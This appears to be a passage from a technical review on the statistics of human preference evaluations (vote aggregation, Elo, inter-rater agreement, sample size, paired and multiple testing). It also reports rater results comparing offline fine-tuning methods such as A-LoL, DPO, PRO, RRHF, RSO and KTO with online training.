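Bai and colleagues ran live comparisons in the chat set-up behind HH-RLHF, with a different model producing each of the two responses at every turn. This can show when a model repeats or contradicts itself. But after the first turn, each model may be replying to a history that includes the other's responses, so the result does not show how well either would have performed in a conversation on its own.

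### Combining several votes on one item

Mei and colleagues found that three was the most common number of raters among papers that stated it. Researchers usually combine the votes on each item, most often by majority. Majority voting makes a lead look larger. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring method A on every item, A gets 60% of the votes but wins the majority on 65% of items with three raters and 68% with five. Win rates from studies with different numbers of raters therefore aren't directly comparable unless the researchers also give the share of individual votes.

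Majority voting also treats a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) point out that removing one rater can change the outcome of a close item, and enough such changes can alter the ranking of the methods. Their alternative estimates how often each rater mistakes one label for another, then gives partial credit for uncertain items. In tests with unreliable raters, it produced more stable rankings than majority voting. But it assumes that every item has a correct answer, which is doubtful when raters disagree about taste. Averaging the votes on each item is simpler and doesn't require that assumption.

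With four options, three raters can each choose a different one, leaving no majority. Baheti and colleagues dropped those items, which left 172 to 183 of the 200, depending on the method. The dropped items are probably among the closest or most disputed, so removing them tends to exaggerate the winner's lead. It also means the methods were judged on slightly different sets of prompts.

The treatment of items with no majority can change the win rate. In an invented example, a method has 90 wins, 22 ties and 60 losses, and 28 items have no majority. Counting ties as half a win, the win rate is 58.7% if those 28 items are dropped and 57.5% if they are counted as ties. It would be 50.5% if all 28 were losses and 64.5% if all were wins. These extremes are unlikely, but readers can only work them out if the researchers report how many items they dropped.

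Averaging scores can hide a different kind of disagreement. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a political joke that three people rated 0 for offensiveness and three rated 2. The mean is 1, the same as if all six had called it mildly offensive. The variance separates the two cases, at 1.2 and 0. Zhang and Çöltekin also propose an "opposition index", which is

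$$2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1-P_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the three quantities are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. It equals 1 for the evenly split joke and 0 when everyone chooses the middle. For harmlessness ratings, a high value warns that an apparently mild response seriously offends some people.

### Win rates and Elo scores

Let $W$ be a method's wins and $T$ its ties in $n$ comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win, the win rate and its standard error are

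$$\hat w = \frac{W + T/2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{W + T/4}{n} - \hat w^2\right)}.$$

The standard error measures how much the win rate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with a new sample of comparisons. Adding 1.96 standard errors to the win rate and subtracting 1.96 from it gives the ends of an approximate 95% confidence interval.

If a method has 100 wins, 40 ties and 60 losses, counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 60%, with a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval from 54% to 66%. Leaving out the ties gives 62.5%, with an interval from 55% to 70%. Both calculations are legitimate, but readers need to know which one the researchers used. "Neither" votes can also count as half a win, as long as the researchers report them separately as well. Otherwise, a method could have a respectable win rate even if many of its responses,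 and its opponent's, were unacceptable.

Many researchers convert win rates into Elo scores, a scale that comes from chess. If $\Delta$ is the first model's score minus the second's, then

$$P(\text{first model wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}, \qquad \Delta = 400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, and a 200-point lead to 76%. Bai and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, so a positive gap gives the lower-rated model's win rate, which is 36% for 100 points. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, and one point of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points.

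Elo scores are convenient for comparing many models because one calculation can use all the votes, but they can make small differences look precise. With 200 votes, not counting ties, the 95% interval around a 50% win rate is about 7 percentage points either way, or 48 Elo points, so a 30-point Elo lead could easily be due to chance.

### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. It can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In this invented example, two raters check 100 responses for harm:

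| | Rater 2: harmless | Rater 2: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: harmless** | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| **Rater 1: harmful** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the responses. But two people who each said "harmless" 93% of the time at random would agree on $0.93^2 + 0.07^2$, or 87%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

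$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.90-0.87}{1-0.87} \approx 0.23.$$

If the raters had found half of the responses harmful and still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80. The value in the table is low because the raters agreed on only two of the twelve responses that either of them called harmful, and those twelve matter most in a safety study.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and is 0.24 here. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it allows for more than two raters and missing votes, and it can weight a disagreement between 1 and 5 more heavily than one between 4 and 5. Both measures become unstable when a category is very rare. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) got a negative alpha for one question because almost no item had a positive answer, and they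 warned against reading it as serious disagreement.

When raters choose between two shuffled responses and cannot declare a tie, chance agreement is close to 50%. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on HH-RLHF therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26, and the 73% among InstructGPT's labellers to about 0.46. With agreement this low, the verdict on any single item is unreliable, but a win rate can still be precise because it averages many votes.

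### How many votes are enough?

The answer depends mostly on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for decisive votes:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the probability of detecting a difference that does. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for 80% power, or 1.96 and 1.28 for 90%. Halving the difference quadruples the number of votes:

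| True win rate | Elo gap | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 108 | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 147 | 49 | 66 |

The required number of votes excludes ties. If raters call 30% of comparisons ties, a study that needs 785 decisive votes has to collect about 1,120 in total.

The median sample in Mei and colleagues' audit was 170 items. If each item were a comparison with one decisive vote, a study of that size would have about a 25% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and a study with 200 votes would have a 29% chance. Small studies also tend to overestimate the differences they detect. With 200 votes, a result is statistically significant only if the observed win rate reaches about 57%, so a true win rate of 55% is either missed or overestimated.

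Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive votes and using its win rate in the formula. In one example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 votes implies that the full study needs about 731 votes for 90% power. But the 95% interval for such a pilot runs from 42% to 70%, so the full study could need 66 votes or many thousands. It is safer to decide beforehand what size of difference would matter in practice, and to use a pilot mainly to find unclear instructions and estimate the share of ties.

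Close contests are not unusual. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena, with at least 200 decisive votes per pair. Six pairs had win rates within ten points of 50%, and a typical one of these would have needed about 500 votes for 90% power. Results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on the Arena as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured prompts. A fixed set can therefore make differences between models easier to detect, but it covers fewer of the things people ask.

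Failing to find a difference does not show that two methods are equally good. To support that conclusion, researchers can decide in advance on a difference too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If the limit is five percentage points either side of 50%, this takes at least 385 decisive votes if they split evenly, and more if they don't.

### Votes that share a prompt or a rater

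The formulas so far assume that the votes are independent. Three votes on the same prompt are not, because all three raters see the same pair of responses. If every item has $m$ votes and $\rho$ is the correlation between votes on the same item, then $n$ votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 63% agreement and evenly split votes, $\rho$ is about 0.26, so 600 votes on 200 prompts are worth about 395. Spending the same 600 votes on 600 different prompts would give a more precise win rate. Some repetition is still necessary to measure agreement, but researchers can limit it to part of the sample. The same correction applies to live conversations, where several votes come from one exchange.

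Sharing raters can do more damage. Lee calculates what happens if all the votes in a study are slightly correlated, as they might be if one person's tastes influenced every vote. A study that needs 1,051 independent votes would need 1,174 if the correlation were 0.0001. If it were 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Lee found almost no such effect from repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena, where people seldom enter the same prompt. The problem is bigger when the same three people judge everything, because adding prompts doesn't reveal what anyone else would have preferred.

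The bootstrap is one way to allow for repeated prompts. A program draws prompts at random from the study, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's votes together, and recalculates the win rate. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Bonagiri and colleagues resample items this way, but their intervals do not include the uncertainty from the choice of raters. Including it would require resampling the raters as well.

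### Common opponents and paired tests

Researchers often compare each method with the same stored response and rank the methods by win rate. This can put them in the wrong order. Suppose raters would rank the responses of methods A and B and a common opponent as follows:

| Prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | B | A | Opponent |
| 5 | A | Opponent | B |
| 40 | Opponent | A | B |

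In a direct comparison, B would beat A on 55 of the 100 prompts, and B's response is the best of the three on most prompts. But A appears better when each is compared with the opponent, because A beats the opponent on 60 prompts and B beats it on only 55.

The indirect design also needs more votes. If A's true win rate against the opponent is 60% and B's is 55%, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 1,530 votes for each method, or 3,060 in total, when the two sets of votes are independent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A would beat B in 55% of direct comparisons, and detecting that preference with the same power takes about 750 votes. The indirect design does let researchers add another method later without repeating the earlier comparisons.

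If both methods faced the opponent on the same prompts, a paired test recovers some of the lost precision. For example, A might beat the opponent on 120 of 200 prompts and B on 104, with both winning on 90 and neither on 66. McNemar's test ignores those 156 prompts because they don't help show which method is better. It uses the other 44, of which A alone won 30 and B alone won 14. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Treating the two win rates as independent samples raises that figure to about 11%, which most researchers would not count as significant. For scores, researchers can subtract one method's score from the other's on each prompt and analyse the differences.

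### Testing many methods, and stopping early

Comparing every pair of five methods takes ten tests. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests, so each pair has to pass at 0.5%. This raises the number of votes needed to detect a 55% win rate from 785 to about 1,330 per pair.

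Researchers who want a full ranking can instead simulate the whole study. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated votes on 24 music transcription systems to find out how many participants were needed to recover the ranking. Reaching the 90% target took at least 80 participants, each making 30 judgements, and the study recruited 106.

Stopping a study as soon as the result looks significant also produces false results, because each extra look at the data is another chance for a random swing to pass as a real preference. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows early stopping. It works like a series of bets. The evidence for a model starts at 1 and, with one choice of bet, is multiplied by 1.2 for each vote for the model and by 0.8 for each vote against it. If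 raters have no preference, the evidence stays at 1 on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Researchers can therefore check after every vote and stop at 20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly favouring that model. If raters actually prefer the model 60% of the time, this would take about 150 votes on average.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also use a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference, and show raters those prompts more often. They then reweight the votes so that the result still applies to the original mix of prompts. Their sorting procedure skips unnecessary pairs and divides the permitted error among the rest. In their experiments, this produced good rankings with 7% to 22% of the full number of votes. Lee proves that choosing prompts offers no substantial benefit in the worst case, when all kinds of prompt are about equally informative.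 The two results are compatible, because early stopping and skipping pairs save votes even in that case. With all of these techniques, it still takes many votes to determine which of two closely matched methods is better.

### What researchers report

Readers often can't check any of this, because the necessary details are missing. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details in each paper and gave credit for any mention, however brief. The median paper had seven:

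| Detail | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence | 9% |
| Advance calculation of sample size | 0% |

A larger audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues found similar gaps. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers described rater training for 18.7% of the tasks and released the instructions for 34.1%. Reporting was worse for model evaluations than for dataset building. It improved over the period, but the audit found no clear jump after the field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. When details are missing, readers can't tell whether the researchers skipped a step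 or just didn't report it.

The most detailed reporting standard is the form in *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), designed for human evaluations of generated text. Researchers record how they selected the outputs and calculated the sample size, who the raters were, and what training they received. They also list the exact question raters saw and the possible answers. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the study starts and publishing it as a preregistration, a public record of the plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends the same for an earlier version of the form. Preregistration makes it harder to choose the tie rule, the checkpoint or the number of votes after seeing which choice favours the new method.

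The form is for human evaluation in general, so its section on the evaluated systems covers only their inputs, outputs, tasks and languages. Researchers comparing offline and online fine-tuning would need to add the decoding settings, the number of training runs and how they chose each checkpoint.

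## Which offline methods did raters prefer?

### Chatbots trained on stored conversations

People rated chatbots trained by offline reinforcement learning before HH-RLHF or DPO existed. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained bots on 14,232 stored exchanges between people and earlier bots. They calculated the reward mostly from the person's side of the conversation, using signals such as sentiment and laughter. Their baseline was Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of every possible next word and favours the highest. Offline, these estimates can be far too high for words that are rare in the stored conversations, and the bot can't correct them by trying those words. One bot learned to ask a question and use the maximum 30 tokens in every turn.

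Jaques and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the pretrained language model, the same KL term that later RLHF methods use. Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the bots for at least three turns and rated them on five seven-point scales. The best bot with the penalty scored 14.7 out of 35, compared with 11.9 for plain Q-learning and 10.6 for another offline method.

The penalized method did less well in a second study, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), which used 45,179 exchanges and 80 new workers, with 40 ratings for each bot. The best penalized bot again beat plain Q-learning, by 12.2 points to 8.7, and was the highest rated of the offline methods tested, but raters preferred the original language model, which scored 16.0. The trained bots repeated themselves more, and Jaques and colleagues suspected that the small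 dataset had taught them a narrow range of rewarded conversations.

### How A-LoL decides what to learn from

Baheti and colleagues took a different approach in 2023. Q-learning treats each word as a separate action with its own expected future reward. A-LoL treats the whole response as one action, which receives one reward. The goal is to maximize the policy's expected reward over the training prompts:

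$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y R(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to change the parameters. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \ln \pi_\theta$, multiplying and dividing by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[R(x,y)\;\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

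The average is now over responses from the reference model, so the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. The ratio corrects for this substitution, so a response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model counts double. The last factor is the ordinary supervised update, which makes a response more probable.

A-LoL then departs from this exact formula in several ways. It uses the stored responses as if the reference model had written them, on the grounds that the reference model learned to imitate them. Anthropic's much larger models actually wrote them, so this is only an approximation. It also replaces the reward with the advantage,

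$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V_{\mathrm{ref}}(x),$$

where $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reward that the reference model can expect on that prompt. In the exact formula, subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt would leave the average gradient unchanged and make it less noisy. But A-LoL also discards every response with a negative advantage, and that does change the gradient. The policy learns which responses to imitate and gets no direct instruction about which to avoid.

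A-LoL clips the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Baheti and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.9, so the ratio can range from 0.1 to 1.9. Without clipping, training broke down completely.

As an invented example, take a response with a reward of 0.72 on a prompt where the reference model expects 0.52. Its advantage is 0.20. The reference model gives it a log-probability of −40, and its weight in the update depends on what the policy gives it:

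| Policy's log-probability | Ratio to reference | Ratio after clipping | Weight (advantage × ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 (start of training) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| −39.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.33 |
| −38 | 7.39 | 1.90 | 0.38 |
| −43 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A second response to the same prompt, with a reward of 0.45, has an advantage of −0.07 and is excluded from training, even if a crowdworker chose it. The last row shows a side effect of the ratio, which is that a good response has little influence on later updates if the policy has drifted away from it.

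The published pseudocode uses the advantage twice, to weight each response and to sample responses with large advantages more often. A response with double the advantage therefore has about four times the total influence. Baheti and colleagues trained the network that estimates $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on only one scored response for each of 280 validation prompts, then used its estimates to decide which third of the training set to discard.

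They tested three variants as well:

- **A-LoL (ref. free)** sets the ratio to 1.
- **A-LoL KL** replaces the ratio with a drift penalty.
- **A-LoL seq.** computes and clips a separate ratio for each token, despite its name.

Clipping changes a smaller share of the ratios in the per-token version, A-LoL seq., than in plain A-LoL. Plain A-LoL uses one ratio for the whole response, and because this is a product of many token ratios, it quickly becomes very large or very small. It was above 1.9 in 66% of cases and below 0.1 in 23%, so clipping set it to one of those two limits 89% of the time. In A-LoL seq., only 24% of the token ratios fell outside that range.

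### Twelve methods on one dataset

The main experiment started from LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023 that had already been fine-tuned on HH-RLHF. Baheti and colleagues trained it on 143,000 conversations with 12 methods, using three random seeds for each. The methods included the four versions of A-LoL, plain supervised fine-tuning, PPO, DPO with and without a reference model, and three simpler methods that weight each stored response by its reward. The last was PRO, from *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023), which trains on ranked lists of responses.

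A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training rewards, and a larger one scored the results on 8,207 test prompts. The helpfulness column below averages the dataset's three helpfulness parts, weighted by number of prompts.

| Method | Average reward | Harmlessness part | Helpfulness parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 54.8 | 41.0 |
| Stored "good" responses | 50.3 | 54.8 | 48.6 |
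| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 60.7 | 48.7 |
| DPO without reference model | 52.3 ± 1.4 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| PRO | 54.1 ± 0.6 | 63.0 | 50.8 |
| Three reward-weighted methods | 54.5 to 55.1 | 62.4 to 63.7 | 51.5 to 52.0 |
| A-LoL (ref. free) | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 63.8 | 53.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 64.3 | 54.7 |
| A-LoL seq. | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 64.4 | 55.1 |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 60.9 | 57.7 |
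| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 64.0 | 42.2 |

DPO had the highest average because the reward model gave it higher scores for helpfulness. The A-LoL models did better on harmlessness. PPO scored well on harmlessness but very badly on helpfulness, mostly because it gave short, safe answers.

Baheti and colleagues tried four learning rates for PPO but used a single rate, 0.0002, for every offline method. DPO's results varied more between seeds than A-LoL's, possibly in part because that rate didn't suit DPO. A-LoL depended on human preferences more than its design suggests, because its scores came from a reward model trained on preference labels.

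### What the raters chose

Baheti and colleagues then chose DPO and three versions of A-LoL for human evaluation. For each of 200 test prompts, three raters compared a model's response with the stored "good" one and chose the first, the second, "tie" or "neither". On red-teaming prompts they picked the safer response, and on the others the more helpful one. These are the results for the items with a majority:

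| Question | Method | Items | Win | Tie | Loss | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | DPO | 43 | 53.5% | 4.7% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| Safer | A-LoL | 45 | 46.7% | 15.6% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Safer | A-LoL seq. | 49 | 63.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| Safer | A-LoL KL | 43 | 53.5% | 9.3% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| More helpful | DPO | 138 | 47.8% | 7.2% | 42.8% | 2.2% |
| More helpful | A-LoL | 127 | 53.5% | 15.0% | 30.7% | 0.8% |
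| More helpful | A-LoL seq. | 134 | 49.3% | 9.0% | 38.1% | 3.7% |
| More helpful | A-LoL KL | 137 | 48.9% | 11.7% | 34.3% | 5.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that people rated the A-LoL models "more safe and helpful than the baselines". DPO was the only competing method in the human study, so the study could test this claim only against DPO. Raters saw no responses from PPO, PRO, supervised fine-tuning or the reference model.

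On safety, A-LoL seq. won 31 of 49 items and DPO won 23 of 43. The gap is about 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval running from about 10 points in DPO's favour to 30 in A-LoL seq.'s. A-LoL KL won at the same rate as DPO, and plain A-LoL won less often. On helpfulness, plain A-LoL had the largest lead over DPO in wins, at 5.7 points, plus or minus 12. A-LoL seq., which had the best safety result, led DPO on helpfulness by only 1.5 points.

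The loss rates are more favourable to A-LoL. Plain A-LoL lost to the stored response on 30.7% of the helpfulness items, while DPO lost to it on 42.8%. If the two methods were equally likely to lose, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That passes the usual 5% threshold for a single test, but not the 0.8% threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons with DPO (three A-LoL variants on two questions). All three variants had lower loss rates than DPO on both questions, but these six results are not independent, because the three comparisons on each question use the same DPO votes.

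Of the 150 helpfulness prompts, 23 had no majority for plain A-LoL and 12 had none for DPO, so these were left out of the earlier rates. When they are included, the two methods' win rates are almost equal, at 45% and 44%. The gap in losses grows slightly, to 26% against 39%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time, which still misses the corrected threshold. The votes therefore suggest that A-LoL gave fewer responses that were clearly worse than the stored one, but there is little sign that it gave more that were better. These tests treat the two sets of votes as independent. Because the models answered the same prompts, a paired test of the individual votes might be more decisive.

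The study gives firmer evidence that some A-LoL models beat the stored responses. Plain A-LoL won 68 helpfulness items and lost 39, and A-LoL seq. won 31 safety items and lost 7. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. DPO's 66 wins and 59 losses on helpfulness are compatible with no preference. These results don't show that A-LoL is better than DPO, since one method can pass a significance test that another narrowly fails without any reliable difference between them.

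Baheti and colleagues published a few examples of responses that won or lost the vote, but they picked these by hand, so the examples don't show how common each kind of response is. When a user asked how to take revenge on an unfaithful ex-girlfriend, the DPO model's response repeated, up to the length limit, that it was a system designed to help people. That response lost to the stored one, while plain A-LoL's response won by offering to help the user work through their feelings.

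Weak answers were enough to win other safety comparisons. The stored answer to a question about how to break someone's hand suggested a "big stick". Plain A-LoL beat it by saying it didn't understand the question, and DPO beat it with a repetitive speech about wanting to do good. On a request for details of the Turkish War of Independence, DPO won with a full paragraph, while the A-LoL models gave no useful information.

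Greedy decoding may have contributed to DPO's repetition. Every offline model used this method, which always picks the most probable next token and is prone to loops, but sampling might have helped DPO more than A-LoL. DPO's responses were also longer and less varied on average. If the reward model penalized repetition less than people did, that would explain why it scored DPO higher on helpfulness while raters slightly favored A-LoL.

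Baheti and colleagues also report practical advantages of A-LoL that would matter even if raters had no preference between the models. The average reward of the A-LoL versions that people rated varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points across the three seeds, compared with 0.8 for DPO. A-LoL needed 6,093 training steps, while most other offline methods took 9,000, and it finished sooner than supervised fine-tuning even counting the roughly four hours spent scoring the training set. PPO took about six days, roughly six times as long as offline training.

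GPT-4 also tended to prefer A-LoL, on twice as many prompts. On helpfulness, A-LoL seq. won 54.7% of 247 items and DPO won 41.2% of 260, a gap of 13.5 points with an interval of about 9 points either way. The gap remains statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. However, the prompt told GPT-4 that good responses avoid repetitive or irrelevant details, and including such details was DPO's main weakness.

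A further experiment tested whether A-LoL can learn from poor data. Baheti and colleagues trained a small dialogue model on 88,000 Reddit replies with many upvotes, and separately on 87,000 with many downvotes. A-LoL seq. scored 3.28 out of 5 after training on the upvoted replies, up from 2.93 for the starting model, and 3.18 after training on the downvoted ones, up from 2.87. The filter had removed about 48% of the downvoted replies and 36% of the upvoted ones. But the scores came from the same five automatic measures that supplied the training reward, so people might have seen a larger difference between the two models.

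### PRO, RRHF and other offline methods

Several other offline methods have human ratings, though in each case the team that proposed the method also ran the comparison. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, wanted something simpler than PPO. RRHF takes several responses to a prompt, which may come from the starting model, another model or a person, and has a reward model score them. The policy's own score for a response, $p_i$, is its average log-probability per token. Training then minimizes

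$$\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)$$

plus an ordinary supervised loss on the highest-scoring response. If the policy gives the worse of two responses −1.0 per token and the better one −1.2, the penalty is 0.2. Once the better response has the higher score, the penalty is zero, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap.

Given a ranked list of responses, PRO trains the policy to prefer the best response to all the others, then the second best to those below it, and so on. It trains a preference more strongly when the reward model gives the two responses very different scores, and it too adds a supervised loss.

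*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) describes a method that trains a model on text containing a bad response and a good one, each labelled in words, and then prompts it for a good one at test time. In the human evaluation, the model's responses replaced the assistant's lines in stored conversations while the user's lines stayed the same, so a user could seem to reply to something the assistant had not said.

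All three methods used HH-RLHF and models with about 6 or 7 billion parameters:

| First method against second | Size of study | First better | Tie | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF against stored "good" responses | 100 pairs | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| RRHF against PPO | 100 pairs | 27% | 48% | 25% |
| RRHF against RRHF trained for a second round | 100 pairs | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| PRO against stored "good" responses | Probably 80 pairs | 22.5% | 56.3% | 21.3% |
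| PRO against RRHF | Probably 80 pairs | 40% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Chain of Hindsight against supervised fine-tuning, helpfulness | 75 raters | 34.7% | 45.7% | 19.6% |
| Chain of Hindsight against supervised fine-tuning, harmlessness | 75 raters | 44.0% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| Chain of Hindsight against PPO, helpfulness | 75 raters | 33.4% | 40.8% | 25.8% |
| Chain of Hindsight against PPO, harmlessness | 75 raters | 40.3% | 38.8% | 20.9% |

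RRHF clearly beat the stored responses. It led PPO by only 27 to 25, which is no evidence for Yuan and colleagues' claim that it outperformed PPO. In the second round, the policy trained on new responses from the first-round model. Raters preferred the result in 10 of 100 pairs and saw no difference in the other 90. A 10-to-0 split is unlikely to be luck. Several raters also judged 30 extra pairs, choosing either response or a tie, and any two of them gave the same verdict 57.7% of the time.

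*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* reports that people found PRO's responses better than the human-preferred ones in HH-RLHF. The study's size is inferred from its percentages, which are all multiples of five within each of the dataset's four parts. That fits 20 items per part, or 80 in total. With 80 items, the claim would be based on 18 wins and 17 losses. The comparison with RRHF would be 32 wins to 18, which is borderline.

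The same paper also reports an independent test of Chain of Hindsight on LLaMA-7B. A reward model scored it 45.0, below supervised fine-tuning (48.8), RRHF (52.3) and PRO (55.4). In the original Chain of Hindsight study, people preferred the method to supervised fine-tuning. The two results used different base models and judges, so either the advantage depends on the implementation or the reward model did not measure something that raters valued.

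These results don't support a single ranking of the methods, because the evidence for each comparison is weak and the studies used different prompts and raters. Raters leaned towards PRO over RRHF and towards A-LoL over DPO, but the ranking of DPO above PRO came from Baheti and colleagues' reward model rather than from people.

Two studies compared DPO with a rival more directly. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) kept DPO's loss and changed the source of the pairs. Responses from the best possible policy would make ideal training data, and the method, called RSO, imitates them by filtering. It draws 64 responses from the starting model and accepts each with probability

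$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a response half a point below the best one has a 37% chance. A reward model then ranks the eight accepted responses in pairs, and the policy trains on those pairs.

Crowdworkers compared three versions on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and picked the best response, with three raters per item:

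| Source of the training pairs | Chosen as best | Average quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs (ordinary DPO) | 15% | 3.04 |
| Unfiltered responses from the starting model | 22% | 3.21 |
| Filtered responses (RSO) | 31% | 3.37 |

With a different loss, the shares were 13%, 22% and 33%, so raters' choices depended much more on the source of the pairs than on the loss. Vote-splitting doesn't explain DPO's last place either, because the two versions most likely to split votes both finished ahead of it. Across the whole study, including summaries, 47 raters completed a median of 16 tasks each. If the mean was similar, each of the four comparisons had about 60 items, and DPO's deficit against RSO with the original loss would be borderline statistically significant. On Reddit summaries, ordinary DPO beat the unfiltered version by 21% to 10%, so new responses helped there only after filtering.

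*KTO* (2024) found the clearest difference between two offline methods. It compared DPO with a new method, KTO, that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. Workers at an annotation company chose the "more appropriate" of two responses, one from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and one written by a person, taken from a public set of conversations called OpenAssistant. They could not choose a tie. KTO's model won 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's won 62.1% of 214. The gap of 10.8 points has a 95% interval from about 2 to 20, so it is probably real but could be small. Raters did not judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the study left out coding and other questions that needed specialist knowledge.

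## Do raters prefer models trained online or offline?

Most of those studies compared one offline method with another. Fewer showed the same raters both an offline-trained and an online-trained model, and their results depend on the online method used. Raters clearly preferred online DPO to offline DPO. The best offline method in each study that used PPO did about as well as PPO or better, though two weaker offline methods did worse. No team reported that the main method it proposed clearly lost.

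### Anthropic's weekly retraining

Bai and colleagues retrained their models weekly in 2022 because their early data contained few good responses, which gave the preference models few examples of a good response compared with a better one. Newer policies produced better responses, which were harder to choose between. The final preference model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the base tranche, 70% from the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% from the online tranche.

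Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which would have made the new comparisons less varied. To limit this, the team had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy during the same period, taken from different weeks and stages of training.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online models to models trained only on the earlier, static data. But the online models were trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, including a preference model that could process twice as much text.

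To remove those advantages, the team trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only the base tranche, and the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three tranches. When crowdworkers compared snapshots from both training runs, the policy trained on the mixture had clearly higher Elo scores, so the extra data can't explain the whole improvement.

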